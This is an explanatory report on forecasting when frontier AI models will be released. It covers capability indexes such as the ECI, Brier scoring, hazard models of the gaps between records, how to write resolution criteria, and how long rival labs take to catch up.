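# Forecasting when the next frontier AI model will arrive, and which developer will reach AGI first

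## Frontier models, releases and what makes two models comparable

Forecasters of frontier AI put dates and probabilities on what the leading developers will do next. They ask how many weeks Google will take to match OpenAI's newest model, or which lab or country will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Much of the difficulty is in wording these questions precisely, because a dozen tests could decide whether one model "matches" another, and a company may announce a model weeks before ordinary customers can use it.

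A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the best measured capability on the day of its release. OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google's DeepMind division (Gemini) build most of them. Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) compete with them in the United States. The strongest Chinese developers, among them Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), score somewhat lower on most combined measures. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models' weights private and sell access to the models.

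The lead changes quickly. According to the technology site TecAdmin (2026), within ten days in November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available, and OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From training run to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and images. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Further training, which developers call alignment, shapes how the model treats its users and which requests it refuses. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research behind the model.

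A developer can give a model a new version number without doing a new pre-training run. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash derives from Gemini 3 Flash, which derives from Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. This helps explain how a lab can release models a few weeks apart when a full development cycle takes much longer.

Developers test a model internally and with outsiders before launching it. In *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that Google invests heavily in both kinds of testing, but that he thought nothing could replace hundreds of millions of users trying the model. In 2026 Google added a restricted preview between testing and general sale. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google unveiled the model on 28 October but at first let only selected cybersecurity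 companies use it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* describes the same procedure for the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon.

The Gemini 4 family gives a rough idea of how long the late stages of development take. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Gemini 4 was in pre-training when Alphabet, Google's parent company, presented its second-quarter results in July 2026. Google announced Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*) and released it on 13 October, according to TecAdmin. Carbon's general release followed on 10 November. Ordinary customers could therefore use the first Gemini 4 model roughly three months after the training run was made public. The whole cycle took at least that long, since the run had already begun by July. Argon and Carbon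 were each released thirteen days after they were announced (own calculation).

A model's release date is properly the date on which outside customers can first use it. Carbon was therefore announced on 28 October and released on 10 November. Plans are weaker evidence than announcements or releases. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but it was still not out on 3 September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

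### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as an 80% chance that a lab releases a certain model by 31 December. To answer a "when" question, the forecaster gives probabilities for several deadlines, perhaps 35% by the end of December, 60% by the end of March and 85% by the end of June. Together, these describe a distribution over dates.

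A single outcome cannot show that 80% was the right probability, but many forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated. This means that events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so about four in five of the events she puts at 80% should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If labs meet half their deadlines, someone who always answers 50% will be perfectly calibrated but will not help anyone tell which deadlines will be met.

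The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a lab an 80% chance of shipping on time scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

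Because the rule squares the error, a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 80%, and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Ten forecasts about the release of the same delayed model will all go wrong together, so they provide little more evidence of the forecaster's skill than one would.

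### Three yardsticks

Two models can be called comparable only if they have a score in common, and a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) doesn't stay useful for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to full marks and the test no longer distinguishes them.

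The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing many models and many tests on a single scale. Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, which borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

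1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points.

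Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing budgets. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a very strong new model may not be included until someone has run enough hard tests on it.

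The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between models that forecasters care about. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an ECI score of 158.6 (interval 156.4 to 165.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 155.1 (interval 152.5 to 163.0). It estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the gap between these two models equals about three months of progress, while the interval for GPT-5.5 alone spans about eight months (own calculation). The errors in different models' scores are partly correlated, so overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Noise could still determine how a question about when Google "reaches 158.6" resolves.

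Published scores also change, because every new result enters the joint estimate. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.4 in the list with GPT-5.5 and 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 mini's score differs by almost four points between two of Epoch's tables, which is more than the slight drift Epoch AI tells readers to expect and may reflect a change of method. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of a step, so ten points at the top of the scale need not mean the same as ten points lower down. This hardly affects which model is ahead, since stretching a scale preserves the order, but it matters more when converting points into months, as the paragraph above does.

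The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, runs every model on the same tasks under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The most heavily weighted evaluations include FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of 132 changes to open-source software, and AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through the files of a long business project. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the AA-Briefcase reports by comparing them in pairs.

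The index is a single number, usually a whole number, and a small lead on it, such as one point, is weak evidence that a model is better. One of the science tests has 70 tasks and another has 40. If the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool, these counts imply a standard error of up to about one and a half points in a model's total, leaving AA-Briefcase aside (own calculation). The difference between two models is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because both face the same tasks.

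Version changes matter more. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came in. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 on 6 August 2026, and a month later gave it 51 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3. On version 5, Astra has 57 and Fable 5.1 has 49, going by the margins in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The tie became an eight-point gap within two months because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

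Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes are converted statistically into ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A model's expected share of wins against another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)), where the difference is its rating minus the other's. Google advertised a 24-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a rating of 1470, which means the new version would be expected to win about 53 of 100 votes against the old one (own calculation). Arena's ranking can differ from that of an index of test results because voters reward style as well as correctness and the mix of prompts shifts over time. For example, Carbon entered version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index in first place but stood fourth on Arena's leaderboard for web development, as The Indian Express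 reported.

### An audit of the evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Its data run to 12 August 2026 and cover 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. Many forecasts estimate a model's capability from its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. To measure capability, Costa used the time horizon from METR, an American research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. No open-weight system in the sample has one. Only seven systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon, so any curve relating the two must be fitted to those seven.

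The audit also tested whether scores from different versions of a benchmark are comparable. METR replaced version 1.0 of its test suite with version 1.1, and seven systems were tested on both. Costa compared the old and new scores on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would have meant that the new scores differed from the old ones by a constant factor. At 1.21, a doubling on the old suite becomes a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (own calculation), so a forecaster who combined the two series would mistake part of the change in measurement for faster progress. Costa ran the same comparison between MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. That slope ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on how he transformed the scores.

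He admits that his evidence is thin in places. He chose the sample himself, the paper is a single-author preprint, and with six or seven shared systems he can reliably detect only departures of at least about 25% from a slope of 1. His regression also treats the old scores as exact, which usually flattens the estimated slope, so the true stretch between the METR versions may be larger. He attributes 52 of the record's 71 substantive measurements to one programme, METR's, and warns against treating them as independent confirmations.

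None of this rules out forecasting release dates, and Costa acknowledges that a model of release dates may be useful without compute figures. Problems arise when a question also requires the new AI model to score at least as high as another.

### How often a frontier model appears

Published figures for the interval between frontier models range from about a week to more than two years, mainly because sources count different things.

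| What counts | Gap between one and the next |
|---|---|
| Every flagship from seven labs (Segreto) | 38 days on average in 2023, 8 days in 2026 to mid-July |
| Flagships from OpenAI alone (Segreto) | 103 days on average in 2024, 35 days in 2026 to mid-July |
| Models that set a new ECI record | median of about seven weeks (own calculation) |
| Whole-number GPT generations, from GPT-4 on | 29 months, then 13 months (own calculation) |

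The shortest gaps between releases come from a newsletter. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. He left out image, video and embedding models and treated a family launched on one day as a single release. Under these rules, the gap shrinks whenever another lab starts releasing models or one already counted starts selling intermediate versions, even if no model gets better. Segreto calls this a composition effect.

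His list also has gaps and errors. He writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, at 154.6, within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro. He also puts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months later; the 29-month gap was between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A count like this illustrates how crowded the market has become, but forecasters should not use it as a base rate.

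Record-setting models, which score higher than every earlier release on a chosen measure, are a better unit because a lab cannot raise the count by releasing models more often unless each one beats the previous record. GPT generations depend on how OpenAI names its models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as AFP (2026) reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Between the two, OpenAI sold GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and several variants, and some of these also set records.

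Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up using four versions of the data: record-setting models only; the numbered mainline releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a line drawn between successive records. It included the line because frequent releases alone can look like fast progress. The main finding, an acceleration on three of four measures, held in all four versions. A forecaster can run the same check by calculating the base rate under two or three counting rules and seeing whether the answer changes.

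### Writing the question

The question "When will Google match GPT-6 Astra?" has no answer as worded. Forecasters need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. To compare models, those rules must cover at least six points.

| Point | What the rules must fix | One workable choice for the Google question |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The test, its version and who runs it | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5.0, in the company's own published results |
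| Margin | How close counts as a match | A score equal to or above Astra's on the same version |
| Model tier | Which models and settings qualify | Google's best general-purpose model at its best published setting, against Astra at "max" |
| Access level | Announcement, restricted preview or release | Any paying customer can use the model |
| Date source | Whose date decides, and what to do if the score comes later | Google's release notice, with 30 days for a score to appear |
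| Names and cancellations | What happens if a model changes its name, has a successor or never appears | Any Google model counts, the target stays the Astra of September 2026, and no release by the deadline means "no" |

Under these rules, Google matched Astra on 10 November 2026, 68 days after OpenAI began the rollout. Carbon scored 59 and Astra 57. If a restricted preview were enough, the date would be in the last days of October. If a model had to score at least three points above Astra, Carbon would fall short and the date would be 18 November, with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 according to Google figures quoted by TecAdmin. On the ECI, we can't tell whether Google has matched Astra until Epoch lists a Gemini 4 model with enough usable scores.

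Which of two models ranks higher can depend on which tests or tasks are counted. KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Carbon beats Astra on most tests in Google's own table but trails it by 61.2% to 65.5% on the software-engineering benchmark FrontierSWE 2. Carbon also leads Astra by 10.9% to 9.6% on GDPx, a test of 206 hard professional tasks run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. But Astra moves into first place when SemiAnalysis removes the tasks on cybersecurity, biology and alignment, according to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*. Some models refuse such tasks on safety grounds, and a refusal scores the same as a failure. Anyone writing a forecasting question therefore has to decide whether to count refusals as failures.

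Comparing two models on the same version is better than checking whether one reaches a fixed score. Astra had 53 points in September. If a question had asked when Google would "reach 53", a Google model with 54 on version 5 would have met the condition despite being three points behind Astra on that version.

Rules that specified "Gemini Pro" would not have covered the Gemini 4 models, because Google dropped the old Pro and Flash labels. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that forecasters were waiting for in the summer, had still not appeared at the start of September. Rules also need to specify what kind of access counts as a release. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its verification. With GPT-6.2 Astra on sale from 17 November, a question that said only "Astra" would also leave it unclear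 which model Google had to match.

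## Calculating a base rate for the next frontier release

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, under fixed counting rules. Here the event is a new record on the ECI, and the data are the number of days between consecutive records. Calculating the rate from the dates takes a few minutes, but deciding which dates to include and how much to infer from so few is harder.

### The record table

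Epoch AI's list of record-setting models uses the index as it stood on 1 September 2026. It ends with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, so the three later records come from other sources. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on 9 November. The release date of Fable 5.1 comes from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). The last column and all later figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

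| Record-setting model | Lab | Release | ECI | Days to next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
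| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
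| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 Sep 2026 | 164 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 Sep 2026 | 166 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 Nov 2026 | 174 | unsettled |

The last two scores come from different editions of the index. By November, Epoch had re-estimated Astra at 169, so Fable 5.2 beat the old record by about five points, not eight.

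GPT-4 led for 352 days, far longer than any later model. The 18 gaps from Claude 3 Opus to Astra total 917 days, with a median of 48 days, a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of about 27. In July 2026 Epoch AI also found a median lead of about seven weeks, using a slightly different list. Including the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2 raises the median to 49 days and the mean to 52.

It is unclear whether OpenAI set another record eight days later, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as topping the ECI, but that description doesn't show which is ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists nothing newer on the index up to 3 December.

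Fable 5.1 is a doubtful entry. It counts as a record only if we compare its 164 with the 162.5 that Fable 5 had in an earlier edition, and it then led for two days. Without it, the 17 gaps up to Astra average 54 days.

The choice of date matters too. Epoch's July table lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. By publication date, o3 would have taken the record three days after o1's release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores lower than o3, would never have held it. The table above uses release dates.

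### Constant and rising hazards

A mean of 51 days doesn't tell a forecaster how likely a record is in the next month. For that she needs the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If T is the waiting time, f(t) its probability density and S(t) the chance of still waiting after t days, the hazard is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of a record within t days is

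P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ),

where μ is the mean gap. With μ = 51 days the hazard is about 2% a day, whether the last record was yesterday or three months ago. A long wait does not make the next record any more imminent.

The Weibull distribution allows the hazard to change with time. It has a shape k and a scale λ:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k).

When k is 1, this is the exponential distribution again. The hazard rises with the wait when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. One way to fit the curve is to choose the k and λ that reproduce the mean and standard deviation of the observed gaps. For the 18 gaps up to Astra, that gives k = 1.93 and λ = 57.4 days, so the hazard is about 0.7% a day on the tenth day after a record and 3.5% a day on the sixtieth.

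If the wait has already lasted s days, the chance of a record within the next t days is

1 − e^((s/λ)^k − ((s+t)/λ)^k).

After 60 days without a record, for example, (60/57.4)^1.93 is 1.09 and (90/57.4)^1.93 is 2.38. The chance of a record in the next 30 days is therefore 1 − e^(1.09 − 2.38), or 73%.

| Chance of a new record | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Observed, to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
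| Within 30 days of the last one | 45% | 25% | 4 of 18 |
| Within 60 days | 69% | 66% | 13 of 18 |
| Within 90 days | 83% | 91% | 16 of 18 |
| In the next 30 days, after 60 without one | 45% | 73% | 3 of 5 |

The curves nearly agree at 60 days and differ most in the first month and after a long wait. In the first month, the rising-hazard curve is much closer to what happened. A rising hazard is also plausible because a company that has just launched its best model seldom has a better one ready the following week. With many independent labs, the combined hazard would be closer to constant, since some lab would always be about to launch. But OpenAI set 14 of the first 20 records in the table, so its release schedule still affects the combined hazard.

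Neither curve was fitted to Fable 5.2, so its release is a small test of both. On 3 September, both gave about a one in four chance that Astra would hold the record for at least 67 days, as it did, so the length of the wait doesn't favour either. Forecasts made partway through would have differed more. By 2 November, after 60 days without a new record, the constant hazard gave a 45% chance of one in the next 30 days, and the rising hazard gave 73%. The record came a week later. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.30 for the constant hazard and 0.07 for the rising one, but a single outcome is weak evidence for choosing between them.

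### How much 18 gaps can support

If we treat the gaps between releases as independent draws from one distribution, we can reject a constant hazard, which would produce gaps this even less than 1% of the time.

The observed gaps are too few to show precisely how steeply the hazard rises. A maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the curve that makes those gaps most probable, gives a shape parameter of 1.86, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.3 to 2.7. Across that interval, the 73% estimate for a record after 60 days without one could range from about 54% to 89%. A forecaster who reports 73% should be ready to revise it substantially on modest evidence about a particular lab.

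The results also depend on whether one doubtful entry, Fable 5.1, is included. Leaving it out raises the shape parameter from 1.93 to 2.24 and lowers the chance of a record in the first month from 25% to 19%.

Eighteen gaps are also too few to show whether new records are coming faster. The six gaps from Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 2.5 Pro average 66 days and the next twelve average 43, but the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. A forecaster who picks the dividing line after seeing the data should discount it further. Only two gaps after GPT-4's exceeded 90 days, so the curves are close to guesswork for a model that has already led for three months.

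The independence assumption is also doubtful because the same few labs produce all the records and can react to each other's launches. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and both scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's July table. Counting both as records would add a gap of zero days.

### What the score trend adds

The dates don't show how much each record raised the score. The best score began rising at a nearly steady 14 points a year in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

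The trend gives a rough check on the mean gap. The twelve steps from o1-mini to Fable 5 averaged 2.2 points each. At 14 points a year, a step of that size takes about 56 days, close to the actual average of 53. The mean gap therefore depends on step size, so if labs switched to smaller and more frequent improvements, records would come faster with no change in the rate of progress.

A larger jump may also lead to a longer wait for the next frontier release, because rivals have further to go. The two largest jumps in the table are o1-mini's (6.6 points) and o1's (6.0), and the two longest gaps after GPT-4's followed them. Two cases from the same few months can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to expect a longer wait after Fable 5.2, whose five-point jump is the third largest.

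Epoch also publishes a range for the expected score of the next record-setting model, depending on when it appears. It re-estimates the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index, then adds the usual scatter of models around the line. For 12 November 2026, the central value was 168.0 and the 90% interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1, which put Fable 5.2 at the top of the range. If the old trend resumed exactly, its central value would not reach 174 until about mid-April 2027.

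The next record could still come before April, because labs often beat the central line and the top of Epoch's range for 31 December is already 176. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but add that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. For now, the trend is mainly a reason to slightly lower the probability from the waiting-time curve.

### A new record is not always a new leader

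Reporters easily confuse a change of leading model with a change of leading lab. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. That number comes from Epoch's count of leading models, many of which were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models.

The table above shows 19 records after GPT-4's, up to and including Astra's. Ten of them put a different lab in the lead, starting on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic took the record from GPT-4. From that day until 3 September 2026, OpenAI led 73% of the time, Anthropic 23% and Google 4%.

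OpenAI's spells in the lead lasted longer on average than its rivals'. Its four completed spells in that period lasted 72, 200, 216 and 180 days, an average of 167. When a rival held the lead, OpenAI took it back after 40, 84, 16, 23 and 86 days, an average of 50. The base rate for a change of leading lab in the next two months therefore depends on who leads today. Only nine completed spells are available to estimate it, half the number of gaps between records.

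Model rankings can differ between indexes. Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On the ECI, it displaced OpenAI's Astra.

### One lab's own releases

Many questions are about a single company's next model, whether or not it sets a record. Anthropic's Opus models are a good example because the name has been kept through several updates. Epoch's data include seven release dates: Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 4.1 on 5 August, 4.5 on 24 November, 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May and 5 on 24 July. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

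The gaps between Opus releases are 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Their median and mean are both 70 days, and their standard deviation is 21 days. The spread relative to the mean is much smaller than for ECI records, because one company's releases follow its own schedule, while the records depend on several companies. A Weibull curve fitted to these seven gaps gives about a 3% chance of a new Opus within 30 days of the last, compared with 25% for a new record by any lab.

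Counting from 22 September, the median of all seven gaps gives 1 December for the next Opus, and the average of the last four gaps, 57 days, gives 18 November. Seven gaps are too few to choose between these estimates statistically, so a sensible forecast spreads its probability over both.

In Epoch's September data, none of the seven Opus models set a record. Opus 5.5 came closest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in October that it shared the top spot with Astra, but Epoch later gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable. A forecast of when Anthropic would retake the ECI lead would have tracked the wrong product if it were based on Opus releases, because Anthropic regained the lead with a new line called Fable.

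OpenAI's whole-number generations are a far weaker basis for a forecast. There are only two gaps between them, of 29 and 13 months, so assuming a constant hazard, the 95% interval for the mean gap runs from about 230 days to 14 years. OpenAI also made seven numbered releases after GPT-5, counting GPT-5.3 Codex and ending with GPT-6 Astra, at an average interval of 56 days. The date of the next numbered release is reasonably predictable, unlike that of GPT-7.

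### Errors that distort the base rate

Forecasters often average the completed gaps between records and leave out the one still running. The running gap is censored, meaning we know only that it will last at least as long as it has so far. On 31 August 2026, by Epoch's September list, there were 16 completed gaps after GPT-4's, with a mean of 52 days, and Fable 5 had led for 83 days. Under a constant hazard, the correct estimate of the rate is the number of records divided by all the days observed, including those in the unfinished gap. That makes the mean gap (831 + 83)/16, or 57 days. Leaving out the running gap makes records look more frequent than they are, and the error is largest when the current lead is unusually long.

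In early February 2024, GPT-4 had led for almost eleven months. A forecaster who counted only completed gaps between records would have had no data, even though those months were good evidence that records were rare.

Pooling all the years together is just as harmful. Adding GPT-4's 352 days to the other 18 gaps raises the mean from 51 to 67 days. The standard deviation becomes larger than the mean, and the same fitting method now gives a Weibull shape of about 0.9. The hazard would then appear to fall with time, so the longer the wait so far, the longer the expected remaining wait. The later gaps suggest the opposite. There are good reasons to separate the periods, since GPT-4 faced few rivals at launch and Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. However, a base rate without the early data is reliable only if today's conditions last, and it is little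 help in predicting another outlier like GPT-4.

Scores are not fixed either, and a later edition of the index can add or remove a record. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have swapped places twice:

| Edition | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | 161.0 | 161.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | Fable 5 |

The June figures come from ProPakistani (2026). Under the July order, Fable 5 never set a record, and OpenAI's share of the time in the lead would rise from 73% to as much as 82%. A later release date in the September list also lengthens the time Gemini 2.5 Pro took to overtake o1, from 98 days in Epoch's July analysis to 104.

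Epoch changed its statistical method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, which is more than the margin by which four of the records in the table beat the previous one. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100% on the index's curve, so someone has to choose a slightly lower number to replace perfect benchmark scores.

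A forecaster can guard against this by requiring a minimum margin. If a model must beat the last counted record by at least one point, Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5 no longer count, and the mean gap up to Astra rises from 51 to 63 days. The forecaster should choose between these figures based on the wording of the question. If any increase in the published score counts, small and possibly spurious records belong in the base rate.

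The last common error is to count the wait from the day someone asks the question. Just after a record, the observed chance of another within 30 days is 4 in 18, or 22%. On a random day between February 2024 and September 2026, the chance was 53%, because on most such days part of the wait was already over. The average remaining wait from a random day was 32 days, more than half the mean gap of 51, because long gaps contain more days and a random date is more likely to fall in one. Each number is correct for the situation it describes, but a forecaster who knows the date of the last record should use it.

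The estimated chance that any model will set a new ECI record between 3 and 31 December 2026 depends only slightly on which model holds the current record. If Fable 5.2 still holds it, 24 days have passed since its release, and a Weibull curve refitted to all 19 gaps gives 46%. If GPT-6.2 Astra took the record on 17 November, 16 days have passed, and refitting the curve with its eight-day gap added gives 42%. The size of Fable 5.2's jump probably matters more, and is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat, perhaps to 35 or 40%.

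## Measuring how long rivals take to catch up

The catch-up lag is the time between one developer reaching a score and a given rival matching it. It measures how far behind that rival is, which can't be worked out from how often new records are set. To calculate it, a forecaster takes the leader's score and release date from one edition of an index, finds the rival's first later release that scores at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases. If the rival has no such release yet, the lag is censored, and the wait so far is included in the calculation as a minimum.

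GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 and fixed at 150 on the ECI, is a convenient target. The lags below, and any others in this section without a named source, are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, in which the newest model dates from 13 August.

| Lab | First model to reach 150 | ECI | Days after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 182 |
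| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 194 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 243 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 244 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 256 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 285 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 358 |
| Mistral (France) | none yet | – | more than 371 |

Z.ai matched GPT-5 a day before Meta did, while DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese lab, took almost a year. The lag between two countries is measured using only the fastest lab in each, so most labs in the country that is behind have a longer lag.

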